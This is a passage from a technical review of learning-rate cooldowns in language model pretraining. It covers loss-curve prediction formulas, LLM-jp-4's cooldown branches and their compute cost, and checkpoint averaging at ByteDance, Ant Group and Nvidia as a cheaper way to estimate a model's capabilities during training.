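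Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, found a flaw in how the formula handles time. They trained a model at a rate of 0.0003 for 8,000 steps, cut the rate to 0.00009 and watched the extra drop in loss build up to about 0.09. It built up quickly at first and then much more slowly than an exponential curve allows. Their own formula replaces C·S₂ with

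$$B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\left[1-\left(1+C\,\eta_k^{-\gamma}\,S_k(t)\right)^{-\beta}\right],\qquad S_k(t)=\sum_{\tau=k}^{t}\eta_\tau$$

The benefit of each cut still arrives gradually, but it follows a power law in the sum of learning rates since the cut instead of the number of steps. B, C, β and γ are fitted constants, and this C is not the C in the earlier formula.

The change of clock matters most near the end of a cooldown. At a learning rate of zero, the weights don't move and the loss can't change, but S₂ in Tissue and colleagues' formula keeps growing, so the predicted loss keeps falling. With the constants above, the formula predicts a loss of 2.674 if the full rate is held until step 46,000 and then cut to zero for the last 4,000 steps. That is lower than for any cooldown in the table. Luo and colleagues prove that the formula always predicts the lowest loss for a schedule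 like this, which drops from the peak rate to zero within two steps. The formula is therefore safe for comparing ordinary cooldowns but not for designing one. Tissue and colleagues knew of the problem and tried a correction, but it hardly changed the fit.

Luo and colleagues compared the two formulas directly by fitting both to the same three runs, which had constant, cosine and two-stage schedules of at most 24,000 steps. They then used both formulas to predict runs with other two-stage schedules, with constant and cosine schedules three times as long, and with WSD schedules, a type not used in the fitting.

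| Model parameters | Mean absolute error in loss, Tissue and colleagues | Mean absolute error in loss, Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

The multi-power law also had the smaller worst-case error at every size on runs outside the fit. On the fitted runs, some advantage would be expected because it has seven fitted constants, compared with the other formula's four plus λ. Repeating one 25-million-parameter run with three random seeds moved the final loss by up to 0.0014, so no formula could predict the loss much more accurately than that. Accuracy fell somewhat at higher peak learning rates.

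Both formulas need far less training than a conventional scaling law, which uses only the final loss of each run. Luo and colleagues used two 24,000-step loss curves to forecast the final loss of a 128,000-step cosine run for the 400-million-parameter model, and missed by 0.007. A conventional fit to six cosine runs of 14,960 to 72,000 steps used almost five times the compute and missed by 0.024.

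The team also searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss. The result resembled WSD, with the learning rate during the cooldown proportional to (1 − u)^1.5, where u is the fraction of the cooldown completed. In real training, this schedule reached a loss more than 0.02 lower than the cosine schedule did, and it also beat WSD schedules with tuned cooldown lengths.

### Functional scaling laws and later versions

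Neither formula came from a theory of training, though Luo and colleagues derived something close to theirs for a simple quadratic loss. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, went further with a model of learning simple enough to analyse for any schedule. Up to constant factors, its expected loss above the irreducible part is

$$M^{-s\beta}+e(t)+\int_0^t K(t-z)\,\big[e(z)+\sigma^2\big]\,\gamma(z)\,dz$$

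The time t is again the sum of learning rates. The first term is the error left by a model of limited size M, where s describes the difficulty of the task and β describes the model's features. The second term, e(t) = (1 + t)^(−s), is the error from what the model has not yet learned. The integral is the error from noise still in the weights. Each moment z of training adds noise in proportion to γ(z), the learning rate divided by the batch size. σ² is the noise in the data, and the "forgetting kernel" K(t) = (1 + t)^(−(2 − 1/β)) gives the share of earlier noise that remains.

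A cooldown works here because the most recent noise has had the least time to fade, so adding less noise near the end helps most. Noise fades only as t advances, and t advances more slowly when the learning rate is lower. If the rate falls to zero too quickly, earlier noise remains in the weights, which is why the near-instant drop fails. Li and colleagues show that rearranging the integral gives almost exactly the multi-power law. In their theory, the best share of training for the cooldown shrinks towards zero on hard tasks as the amount of data grows, but stays roughly fixed on easier tasks.

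The theory covers plain stochastic gradient descent, not AdamW. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) studies signSGD, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient and is a common theoretical stand-in for Adam. At a constant learning rate, signSGD's noise persists however long training lasts, and a WSD cooldown reduces it.

Li and colleagues also tested their formula on language models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. They fitted it on a schedule that lowered the learning rate in two sudden steps, and its predictions for cosine and WSD schedules closely matched the measured curves.

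Papers from 2026 change the formulas' inputs more than their form. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses an effective rate, which is the learning rate adjusted for a measured norm. This lowered the error on nine of ten loss curves. For a WSD run under a method that directly controls the size of each update, the error fell by a factor of almost 20. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small model, makes a similar change to the multi-power law. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) extends the theory to runs that change learning rate and batch size together, and warns that a scaling exponent is not a fixed property of a model and its data. A developer who enlarges the batch partway through training therefore shouldn't assume that constants from before the change still hold.

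A much simpler rule, that a cooldown lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, may sometimes be enough. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a cooldown improved the loss by a constant 2.45 per cent in models that generate text by repeatedly refining a noisy version of it. In the worked example, the loss with a 20 per cent cooldown is also about 2.4 per cent lower than with none, though the two kinds of model are too different for the match to mean much.

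### Calibration, changed data and test scores

A developer cannot estimate C from the stable phase alone. The learning rate is constant there, so every difference η_{k−1} − η_k is zero, S₂ is zero, and any value of C fits the curve equally well. Estimating C takes at least one run in which the learning rate falls, such as a branch from an early checkpoint. The developer could check the choice of λ with a second cooldown of a different length.

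Using an early cooldown to predict later ones assumes that C stays constant during training. Luo and colleagues varied the constant phase before a cut from 4,000 to 28,000 steps and found little effect on the drop. This is encouraging, but the range is short. Calibrating on a smaller model is riskier. Tissue and colleagues found that larger models gain more from a cooldown, and they had to multiply C·S₂ by a power of the parameter count before the formula worked for a model larger than those used to fit it.

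C also depends on the data. Tissue and colleagues state their law for fixed training and validation sets. If a developer switches to better data at the start of the cooldown, the new data and the lower learning rate both change the loss, and a fit would attribute the whole change to the learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) reuses S₂ with a λ of 0.996 for models trained on text and image captions, and had to let the cooldown's benefit vary with the mixture. When text was scarce, the cooldown recovered much of the increase in text loss that the scarcity caused. The benefit for captions shrank slightly as text became scarcer.

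Even an accurate loss forecast does not give a test score. Tissue and colleagues call validation loss a reliable indicator of performance on downstream tasks, but it is more reliable for broad trends than for single tests. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with Luo and colleagues' optimized schedule scored 2.17 points higher than one trained with cosine on LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, and 0.62 points higher on HellaSwag. It scored 0.06 points lower on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 1.08 points higher, which is only three more correct answers out of 277.

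Much of this unevenness comes from how tests turn probabilities into points. For example, if a software task requires ten correct steps in a row and a cooldown raises the chance of getting each step right from 80 to 85 per cent, the chance of finishing the task rises from 11 to 20 per cent. On a multiple-choice question, the same cooldown might raise the probability of the right answer from 10 to 20 per cent without improving the score, because a wrong answer is still more likely. A developer can use the formula to choose a cooldown length or to estimate how much further a short branch's loss could fall, but measuring a dangerous skill still requires testing a cooled model.

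## LLM-jp-4: three cooldown branches from one production run, and their cost

LLM-jp, an open research community centred on Japan's National Institute of Informatics, used cooldown branches in a production run. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models that the community trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens each. The dense model uses all of its 8.6 billion parameters for every token, while the mixture-of-experts model uses only 3.8 billion of its 32.1 billion parameters for any one token. The institute announced both in April 2026, in *Release of New Japanese LLMs*. While the dense model was still in its first phase of pretraining, the team cooled and tested copies of it at three points.

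### The run and its branches

The dense model's learning rate rose to 0.0003 over 2,000 steps and then stayed constant. Each step in the first phase covered 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. The three cooldowns ended after 1, 2 and 3 million steps. Each lasted 100,000 steps, or about 210 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero along the square-root shape.

For the second phase, the team added mathematics and code to the data, enlarged the batch to 8.4 million tokens and trained for another 500,000 steps. It cooled down the learning rate twice, once halfway through the phase, to get a starting point for data experiments, and once at the end.

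| Cooldown of the dense model | Start (trillion tokens) | End (trillion tokens) | Length (billion tokens) | Share of all tokens so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First branch | 1.89 | 2.10 | 210 | 10% |
| Second branch | 3.98 | 4.19 | 210 | 5% |
| Third branch | 6.08 | 6.29 | 210 | 3.3% |
| Second phase, halfway | 7.97 | 8.39 | 419 | 5% |
| Second phase, end | 10.07 | 10.49 | 419 | 4% |

The mixture-of-experts model used batches twice as large in the first phase, so the team halved its cooldown to 50,000 steps and kept the number of tokens the same. If steps matter more than tokens, as the EPFL results suggest, its weights had less time to settle.

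The data mixture stayed the same within each phase, so a jump in scores at the start of a cooldown can't come from better data.

### Why 100,000 steps

Before the production run, the team compared WSD with a cosine schedule on a proxy model. In runs of 100,000 steps, a 20,000-step cooldown already gave a lower final loss than cosine. In runs of 500,000 steps, or about 2 trillion tokens, long cooldowns beat cosine on both loss and the combined Japanese and English test scores. Longer cooldowns performed better across the whole range the team tested. Cooldown length mattered much more than whether the learning rate ended at zero or at the cosine schedule's minimum.

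In *大規模言語モデルの事前学習と中間学習*, a talk on pretraining and mid-training at LLM-jp, Jun Suzuki (鈴木, 2025) showed the 100,000-step comparison and concluded that WSD could match cosine. He said the team switched to make the run easier to manage, not to improve performance. With WSD, the team could change the amount of data during the run and reuse parts of the training. The drawback he listed was that the model's final quality is hard to predict from the stable phase.

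The steady gains from longer cooldowns seem to conflict with the EPFL experiments, where gains levelled off once the cooldown took up about 20 per cent of training. The learning rate may explain the difference. Longer cooldowns also gave better results at a high peak rate of 0.008 when Marin, an open-model project, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. Marin published the results on Weights & Biases as *Deciding the optimal lr schedule (which is cosine)*. Schaipp and colleagues had seen the same at high rates. In Suzuki's chart, the WSD and cosine runs appear to share a peak of 0.0003, whereas the best constant rate at EPFL was only about half the best cosine peak. LLM-jp's constant rate may therefore have been somewhat high, which would favour a long cooldown.

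If so, the cooldowns in the production branches were probably a little short. With a longer cooldown and the same total training budget, each model might have scored somewhat higher, especially the third, whose cooldown was only a thirtieth of its training.

### What happened to the scores

Liu and colleagues tracked the model's performance with two suites of Japanese and English tests. They plot the branch scores as curves and describe the changes in words, but give no table of values. In the first phase, scores rose steadily during the stable stage and then rapidly once each branch's cooldown began. In the second phase, they rose gradually for almost 4 trillion tokens and then sharply when the final cooldown began.

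That last rise was especially large on BBH_COT, a set of difficult reasoning tasks on which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Both require several correct steps in a row, which magnifies small improvements. Agentic tasks also require long chains of steps, so raw checkpoints may understate agentic skills more than simple recall, though the team did not test agentic tasks during pretraining.

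Another reason GSM8K is an imperfect guide is that the training data in both phases included about 3 million tokens of its problems, the size of its public training set. Judging by the sampling weights, the model had seen each problem three or four times before the last cooldown. Some of the jump may come from the model handling a familiar format more reliably.

An earlier LLM-jp experiment shows that this test can give unsteady results. In *An Examination of OLMo2-Based Mid-Training for LLM-jp Models*, Eguchi, Hosokawa and Nakayama (2025) took a finished 7.7-billion-parameter model that scored 14.86 per cent on GSM8K and trained it further on a mixture rich in mathematics and instructions. They either lowered the learning rate to zero or held it at its final pretraining value.

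| Further training | GSM8K, rate lowered to zero | GSM8K, rate held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 56 billion tokens | 46.85% | 51.25% |
| 338 billion tokens | 34.04% | 17.74% |

After the shorter training, the cooled model was 4 points behind, and after the longer training it was 16 points ahead. Pretraining may already have ended at a low learning rate, leaving little noise for a cooldown to remove. That would explain why cooling did not help in the shorter runs, but not the large drop in the longer ones. One GSM8K score is weak evidence about how much a cooldown adds.

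### Could the first two branches have predicted the third?

Liu and colleagues did not publish a forecast that others could check, but the spacing of the branches limits how good one could have been. Let a and b be the scores of the first two branches, at 2.1 and 4.2 trillion tokens. If the score rises by the same amount with every trillion tokens, the third branch should score

$$2b-a$$

If it rises by the same amount with every doubling of the tokens, the forecast is

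$$b+(b-a)\log_2 1.5\;\approx\; b+0.58\,(b-a)$$

With invented scores of 40 and 45 per cent, the two rules give forecasts of 50.0 and 47.9 per cent. The third branch's score could distinguish between the rules only if it were accurate to within about a point.

It probably wasn't, at least on single tests. When Eguchi and colleagues repeated their 56-billion-token recipe with other random seeds, the best repeat scored 53.53 per cent on GSM8K, 2.3 points above the first run. Suppose each branch's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, independently of the others. The gap between forecast and result then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 1² + 1²) × 1.5, or 3.7 points, under the first rule and 2.9 under the second, so a miss of 3 points would not be evidence against either rule. Averages over a dozen tests vary less, but measuring how much less would require repeated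 cooldowns from the same checkpoint, and the team made only one per checkpoint.

The series better supports a more modest forecast, that the final cooldown would bring a sharp rise. All three branches improved soon after the rate began to fall, so by the third there was good reason to expect one. Under Tissue and colleagues' formula, the drop in loss depends on the peak rate and the number of cooldown steps. Both were the same for all three branches, so differences between the branches should mostly reflect progress in the stable phase.

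A developer could also measure the cooldown gap once and add it to every later raw score. This should work well enough for loss. It is riskier for test scores, because a model that can't yet solve any of a test's problems will show no gap, but may show a large one after a few trillion more tokens of training.

With only raw checkpoints, the team would have seen that the model was improving, but would have underestimated the scores it could reach after a cooldown and noticed each milestone late. If a cooldown raises the score by G points and the raw score rises by g points per trillion tokens, the raw curve reaches a given score G/g trillion tokens after a branch would have. If G is 6 and g is 2, the delay is 3 trillion tokens, more than a quarter of LLM-jp-4's pretraining.

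Results from the early branches could not have predicted what the new data would add. To choose that data, the team trained eight more copies of the model from the checkpoint at 3.8 trillion tokens, each for 100,000 steps, with different combinations of five changes to the mixture. Of these changes, only adding a large mathematics corpus clearly raised the average on one of the test suites. None of the three cooldown branches was trained on that corpus.

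The model's GSM8K score rose sharply and then fell during mid-training, and recovered only in post-training. Liu and colleagues think the model had temporarily specialised in the mid-training data without losing the underlying skill. A developer who tested only at the low point would have underestimated the finished model.

Outside users could get more from a branch than its score suggested. For a competition in tuning LLM-jp models, a Hitachi team (2025) started from what was, judging by its name, the instruction-tuned version of the second branch. Training it on about 20 billion tokens of mathematical text and 3 billion tokens of worked answers raised its score on development problems by 25 points. That data amounts to about a ninth of the tokens in the branch's cooldown.

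One run also can't show whether a branch at this scale matches a model trained separately on the same number of tokens. To test this, the team would have had to train three more 8.6-billion-parameter models, on 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, which would have used more compute than all of pretraining.

### The cost of one branch

Training a model takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, of which 2 go into computing the predictions and 4 into computing the gradients. The compute for a cooldown is therefore

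$$C\approx 6\,N\,D_c$$

where N is the number of parameters and D_c the number of tokens in the cooldown. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters in use for each token. One branch of the dense model took 6 × 8.59 billion × 210 billion, or about 1.1 × 10²² operations. The same cooldown for the mixture-of-experts model took less than half as much, 4.8 × 10²¹.

| Dense model | Tokens (billion) | Operations | Share of pretraining |
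|---|---|---|---|
| One first-phase branch | 210 | 1.1 × 10²² | 2% |
| First and second branch | 419 | 2.2 × 10²² | 4% |
| All three branches | 629 | 3.2 × 10²² | 6% |
| Eight tests of new data | 1,678 | 8.6 × 10²² | 16% |
| All of pretraining | 10,486 | 5.4 × 10²³ | 100% |

Testing probably added the 4 per cent shown in the second row. The team chose the third branch as the final checkpoint of the first phase, and the second phase seems to have continued from it, so its tokens were not wasted.

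The branches took little compute compared with the experiments on data. Besides running the eight tests in the table, the team had compared 13 data mixtures before the run by training a 7.7-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens of each. Those comparisons took about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, more than ten times as many as the first two branches together.

A branch took perhaps three days to train. Eguchi and colleagues trained their 7.7-billion-parameter model on 338 billion tokens in 107.3 hours, using 128 H200 GPUs. At that speed, adjusted for the larger LLM-jp-4 model, a branch's 210 billion tokens would take about 74 hours, or 9,500 GPU-hours. Eguchi's team had capped the power of their GPUs, and training would have been faster without the cap.

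### The cost of a series

For a general estimate, suppose that the last cooldown starts after D tokens and that each cooldown lasts a fraction f of the tokens at its own branch point. Suppose also that each branch point comes at r times as many tokens as the one before. Counting back from the end, the cooldowns last fD, fD/r, fD/r² and so on, and together they take

$$fD\left(1+\frac1r+\frac1{r^2}+\dots\right)=fD\,\frac{r}{r-1}$$

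The developer needs the last cooldown anyway to finish the model. Without it, the extra cost is

$$fD\,\frac{r}{r-1}-fD=\frac{fD}{r-1}$$

| Spacing r | All cooldowns, f = 10% | Extra cost, f = 10% | Extra cost, f = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 4 | 13% | 3.3% | 1% |
| 10 | 11% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

A branch at every doubling thus adds a tenth to the training compute if each cooldown lasts 10 per cent. The number of early branches hardly matters, because each is only a fraction of the size of the next. With r = 2, the three largest cooldowns account for 17.5 of the 20 per cent. The spacing matters more, since branching at every 25 per cent increase in tokens instead of every doubling quadruples the extra compute.

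LLM-jp instead spaced its branches evenly and made every cooldown the same length. If each cooldown takes c tokens and the branches are Δ tokens apart, the cooldowns add a fraction c/Δ to the run's training tokens, however long the run lasts. For LLM-jp's first phase this is 0.21/2.1, or 10 per cent, including the final cooldown. Even spacing works badly with cooldowns that grow with the run. If each cooldown takes a fraction f of the tokens trained up to its branch point, n evenly spaced branches in a run of D tokens need fD(n + 1)/2 cooldown tokens in total, or 55 per cent of the run for ten branches at f = 10%.

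### Testing, pausing and separate machines

Running the tests takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, since no gradients are needed. Testing would match the cooldown's compute only if the model read and wrote three times as many tokens as the cooldown contained, or 630 billion for an LLM-jp branch. A demanding agentic evaluation might have 1,000 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a million tokens per attempt. It would process 10 billion tokens and add 1.6 per cent to the cooldown's arithmetic. GPU time would increase by a larger share, because GPUs usually generate text less efficiently than they train on it. These figures also exclude the work of the staff who build and check the tests.

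Some tests require post-training, but this need not add much compute. LLM-jp-4's supervised fine-tuning covered 10.8 billion tokens, about 5 per cent of a first-phase cooldown. For a developer with a good set of tests, most of the compute goes into the cooldown.

The developer also has to decide whether to run the cooldown inside the main job or as a separate one. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change. Its 5,000-step linear cooldown ran as a new job, resumed from the final stable-phase checkpoint. The new job also made the model predict further ahead and added a higher image resolution. These changes do no harm in a finished product, but in a test branch they would make it impossible to tell what the cooldown had done.

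If the developer pauses the main run and uses all its machines for the branch, the result comes quickly and the main model does not change in the meantime. However, this delays the main run by the length of the cooldown plus any time spent waiting for test results. If the branch runs on separate machines, the main run continues without delay. If those machines train at a fraction s of the main run's speed, the main run will have trained on another fD/s tokens by the end of a cooldown of fD tokens.

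With f = 10% and the branch running on machines half as fast as the main cluster, the main run grows by 20 per cent before the branch is ready to test. If the machines are a tenth as fast, the main run doubles, so the test result applies to a model with half the training of the current one. That is acceptable for research but not for a test meant to stop a run at a danger threshold. To avoid this delay, a developer can pause the main run, set aside more machines for the branch, start the branch well before the threshold, or average recent checkpoints instead, which takes almost no further training.

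## Checkpoint averaging at ByteDance, Ant Group and Nvidia as a substitute for cooldowns

Averaging the weights of checkpoints that the main run has already saved avoids the compute and delay of a cooldown branch. ByteDance, Ant Group and Nvidia have tried this on models much larger than those in the EPFL experiments.

### How an average imitates a cooldown

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, a study from Ant Group, derive the link between the two. Suppose a run saves four checkpoints, θ₀ to θ₃, at equal intervals. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the movements of the weights from one checkpoint to the next, so that θ₁ = θ₀ − g₁, θ₂ = θ₀ − g₁ − g₂, and so on. Three of the four checkpoints include the first movement, two include the second and one includes the third. The plain average is therefore

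$$\tfrac14(\theta_0+\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3)=\theta_0-\tfrac34 g_1-\tfrac12 g_2-\tfrac14 g_3$$

A run that started at θ₀ and made the same movements at three quarters, half and a quarter of their size would end at the same point. Those fractions trace a linear cooldown. For any weights c₀ to c_k that add up to 1, the same counting gives

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}c_j\theta_j=\theta_0-\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,g_i,\qquad w_i=c_i+c_{i+1}+\dots+c_k$$

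A developer can also choose the cooldown shape first and calculate the checkpoint weights from it. If the fractions w_i start at 1 or less and never increase or become negative, the matching weights are c_k = w_k for the newest checkpoint, c_j = w_j − w_{j+1} for those in between, and c₀ = 1 − w₁ for the oldest.

| Cooldown imitated | Weights on θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ | Fractions of g₁, g₂, g₃ |
|---|---|---|
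| None (newest raw checkpoint) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Linear | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 |
| Square root, 1 − √u | 0.50, 0.21, 0.16, 0.13 | 0.50, 0.29, 0.13 |

The square-root shape gives the oldest checkpoint half the weight because that cooldown lowers the learning rate early, so later updates contribute little.

The derivation ignores that a real cooldown computes each gradient at the weights the cooling model has reached, whereas an average combines movements from a model still bouncing around at the full learning rate. This matters little in a valley with symmetrical, parabolic sides, because the bounces to either side cancel. In a lopsided valley, the weights spend more time on the gentler side, so even an endless average settles away from the minimum. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, prove this for the loss f(x) = x²/2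 + a(sin x − x), with a between 0 and 1. The error can be small. If a is 0.5 and the bouncing weights have a mean square of 0.2, the average settles about 0.05 from the minimum, and its excess loss is roughly a hundredth of the raw weights'.

The number of checkpoints matters too. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, the ByteDance study, approximate the loss near its minimum by a parabola. If δ_i is the distance of checkpoint i from the minimum and H describes the curvature, the average of k checkpoints has an excess loss of about

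$$\frac{1}{2k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\delta_i^{\top}H\,\delta_j$$

The ByteDance team stresses that averaging works well when checkpoints err in opposite directions. It also works well when their errors are unrelated, because the terms with i ≠ j then cancel on average, so averaging k checkpoints leaves 1/k of a single checkpoint's excess loss.

That argument treats the minimum as fixed, but the model is also moving down the river, and an average lags behind the newest checkpoint. Let h be the loss due to bouncing and Δ the loss the river drops between checkpoints. In the simple two-weight valley, an average of k checkpoints lies above the river at the newest checkpoint by

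$$\frac{h}{k}+\frac{(k-1)\,\Delta}{2}$$

which is smallest when k is about √(2h/Δ). With invented values of 0.06 for h and 0.002 for Δ, the best average uses about 8 checkpoints and leaves 0.0145 of the original 0.06. Later in training, when Δ has fallen to 0.0005, the best number is about 15 and the remainder is 0.0075. Averages should therefore work better, and over longer windows, as progress slows.

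### ByteDance's comparison from one checkpoint

The ByteDance team tested checkpoint averaging on mixture-of-experts models with 7 billion to 200 billion parameters and on dense models with 411 million to 70 billion. To compare averaging with a real cooldown, they took a model with 13 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active for each token, that had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They continued training it in two separate runs of 250 billion tokens each. One run kept the constant rate, and they averaged checkpoints from it. The other followed a cosine cooldown.

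Early on, the averaged model scored well above both continuations, and towards the end it scored about the same as the cooled one. A cosine cooldown barely lowers the learning rate at first, so the early lead was over a model that had hardly begun to cool. The late result is therefore the relevant one for testing, but it comes from a single pair of continuations, which Li, Ma and colleagues plotted as curves without listing the scores.

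They did give scores for stable-phase models before and after averaging. HumanEval consists of 164 short Python problems.

| Model | Test | Raw checkpoint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 1.3 of 13 billion active | HumanEval | 31.1% | 36.6% |
| Mixture of experts, 10 of 100 billion active | HumanEval | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Dense, 70 billion | HumanEval | 50.6% | 57.9% |
| Dense, 70 billion | GSM8K | 85.9% | 91.3% |

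The gains on HumanEval are 9, 12 and 12 problems, which shows how far a raw checkpoint can understate a large model's coding skill. Without a cooled version of each model, we can't tell how much of the cooldown gap averaging closed.

The window tests fit the tradeoff between noise and lag. After 204 billion tokens, averages of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored below the raw model, because they included checkpoints from when the model was much weaker. By the end of training, the spacing mattered less, and averaging 15 checkpoints scored nearly a point higher than averaging 3. The team settled on ten checkpoints, about 8 billion tokens apart for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80 billion apart for the 100-billion-parameter one. Giving recent checkpoints more weight helped early in training but made less difference later.

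Some tests need a fine-tuned model, so it also matters whether averaged weights work as a starting point for post-training. A 150-billion-parameter model that the ByteDance team fine-tuned from averaged weights scored about two points higher on their internal tests of instruction following and unfamiliar tasks than one fine-tuned from the raw checkpoint. They could not reproduce gains of that size with other models, but averaging did no harm.

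### Ant Group's WSM

Tian and colleagues went further and proposed dropping the cooldown. Their warmup-stable-merge (WSM) schedule keeps the learning rate constant after warmup until training ends, and an average of checkpoints serves as the finished model.

Tian and colleagues started with a model of 16.3 billion parameters, 1.4 billion of them active, that had been trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They then trained two copies on another 400 billion tokens of selected, high-quality data. One copy had a square-root cooldown. The other stayed at the constant rate, and they saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens for averaging. For each method, they reported the checkpoint with the highest average score over 41 tests.

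| Test | Cooldown | Plain average | Average imitating a square-root cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 48.3 | 50.0 | 49.6 |
| HumanEval | 79.9 | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 43.3 | 45.2 | 44.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 24.8 | 33.3 | 30.8 |
| GSM8K | 83.6 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Mean of all 41 tests | 62.67 | 63.95 | 64.06 |

The abstract reports gains of 3.5, 2.9 and 5.5 per cent on MATH, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, which appear to be relative improvements. In percentage points, the plain average gained 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9, and the HumanEval gain is three problems. The overall lead of 1.3 points is more convincing because it draws on many tests, but with one run per method, some of it could be luck. An exponential moving average, which gives the newest checkpoints the most weight and so imitates a learning rate that stays high for longer, led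 by only 0.3 points.

The averaged model had better test scores than the cooled one but a higher loss, 0.697 against 0.675. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the averaged model generalises better.

The averaged model kept its lead after both models had the same supervised fine-tuning, scoring 64.07 points against 62.90. On five tests of tool use, the study's closest measure of agentic skill, it averaged 69.96 against 69.22, scoring higher on three and lower on two. Averaging did not damage tool use, but the 0.7-point difference is too small to show that it helped.

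Tian and colleagues found that the amount of training the average spans mattered most. Longer spans tended to score higher, with diminishing returns, as with longer cooldowns. The number of checkpoints within a span mattered less. Over 80 billion tokens, averages of 2, 4, 8 and 16 checkpoints scored 62.77, 63.36, 63.78 and 63.63. A developer who already saves a few checkpoints per 100 billion tokens would therefore gain little by saving more.

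Another of their experiments is more relevant to testing during training than the headline comparison. They branched the main run at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, cooled each branch over 100 billion tokens, and compared the results with averages of four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens of the uncooled run. The averages stayed close to the cooled models at every stage, but without the clear lead they had on the selected data. Tian and colleagues conclude that averages can replace trial cooldowns for estimating a model's strength. The five cooldowns used half a trillion tokens, about 5 per cent of the run.

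### Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super

Nvidia followed that advice in a production run. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120.6 billion parameters, 12.7 billion active, trained on 25 trillion tokens. The learning rate stayed constant until 20 trillion tokens and then fell along the square-root shape. During the stable phase, the team evaluated averaged checkpoints instead of running separate cooldowns. They estimate this could save up to 4 trillion tokens, or 16 per cent of the pretraining compute, by avoiding two cooldowns of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion.

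The team saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about 25 billion tokens, and averaged the checkpoints with coefficients that imitate a square-root cooldown. The longest average combined about 20 checkpoints. Computing it takes roughly 5 × 10¹² arithmetic operations, a few millionths of what one training step takes. Those checkpoints fill about 5 terabytes at two bytes per model parameter.

At each point, Nvidia averaged checkpoints over windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens and kept the average with the best mean score on 12 tests of knowledge, code, mathematics and everyday reasoning. In the stable phase, the averaged checkpoint scored 2 to 4 points above the raw one. The gap narrowed during the real cooldown, and by the end the two scores were nearly equal. The river valley model predicts this, because checkpoints that have settled near the river have little noise for averaging to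 remove.

Those 2 to 4 points are a minimum for the cooldown gap, assuming a real cooldown would have done at least as well as averaging. Nvidia did not cool any branches of the large model during the stable phase, so nobody knows how much of the gap the averages missed. It can't be worked out from the final cooldown, because that also added 5 trillion tokens of training and began just as the data changed to a higher-quality mixture.

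Nvidia compared checkpoint averages with real cooldowns on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Averages that imitated cooldowns of about 500 billion tokens beat the real ones, as in WSM, but those that imitated cooldowns of 1 trillion and 1.5 trillion tokens did not. The team concludes that averaging works best as a substitute for short cooldowns, but notes that a different weighting or more closely spaced checkpoints might do better over long ones. They still used both methods, and the base model that went on to post-training was an average of checkpoints over 500 billion tokens.

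### How picking the best window inflates a score

Every test score contains some luck, and the highest of three scores is more likely than the others to have had good luck. If three windows are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, the best one will on average exceed the true value by 0.85σ. With correlated scores, the excess is

$$0.85\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

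where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Nvidia's windows overlap, so their scores must be fairly strongly correlated. With σ = 2 points and ρ = 0.5, picking the best window would add 1.2 points on a single test. On a mean of 12 such tests with independent errors, it would add only about 0.35, so selection explains little of Nvidia's 2 to 4 points. It could explain more of a narrow win over a cooldown. Tian and colleagues picked the best checkpoint for both methods, which is fairer, but the bias cancels only if they chose from similar numbers of candidates.

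To avoid the problem, a developer can fix the window in advance, or choose it on half of the tasks and report the score on the other half. Trying several windows is still worthwhile when the aim is to find the best performance anyone could get from the current weights, because any score that can be reproduced on fresh tasks is a lower bound on that performance.

### Evidence that a gap remains

Averaging worked less well in the EPFL experiments, where it recovered only part of the drop in loss that a cooldown produces. Hägele and colleagues averaged the weights of a 210-million-parameter model within blocks of 500 steps, then combined blocks to test longer windows. Windows of at most 2,500 steps, or 256 million tokens, worked best. The team recommends using averages to monitor a training run when the remaining gap in loss between averaging and a cooldown is acceptable.

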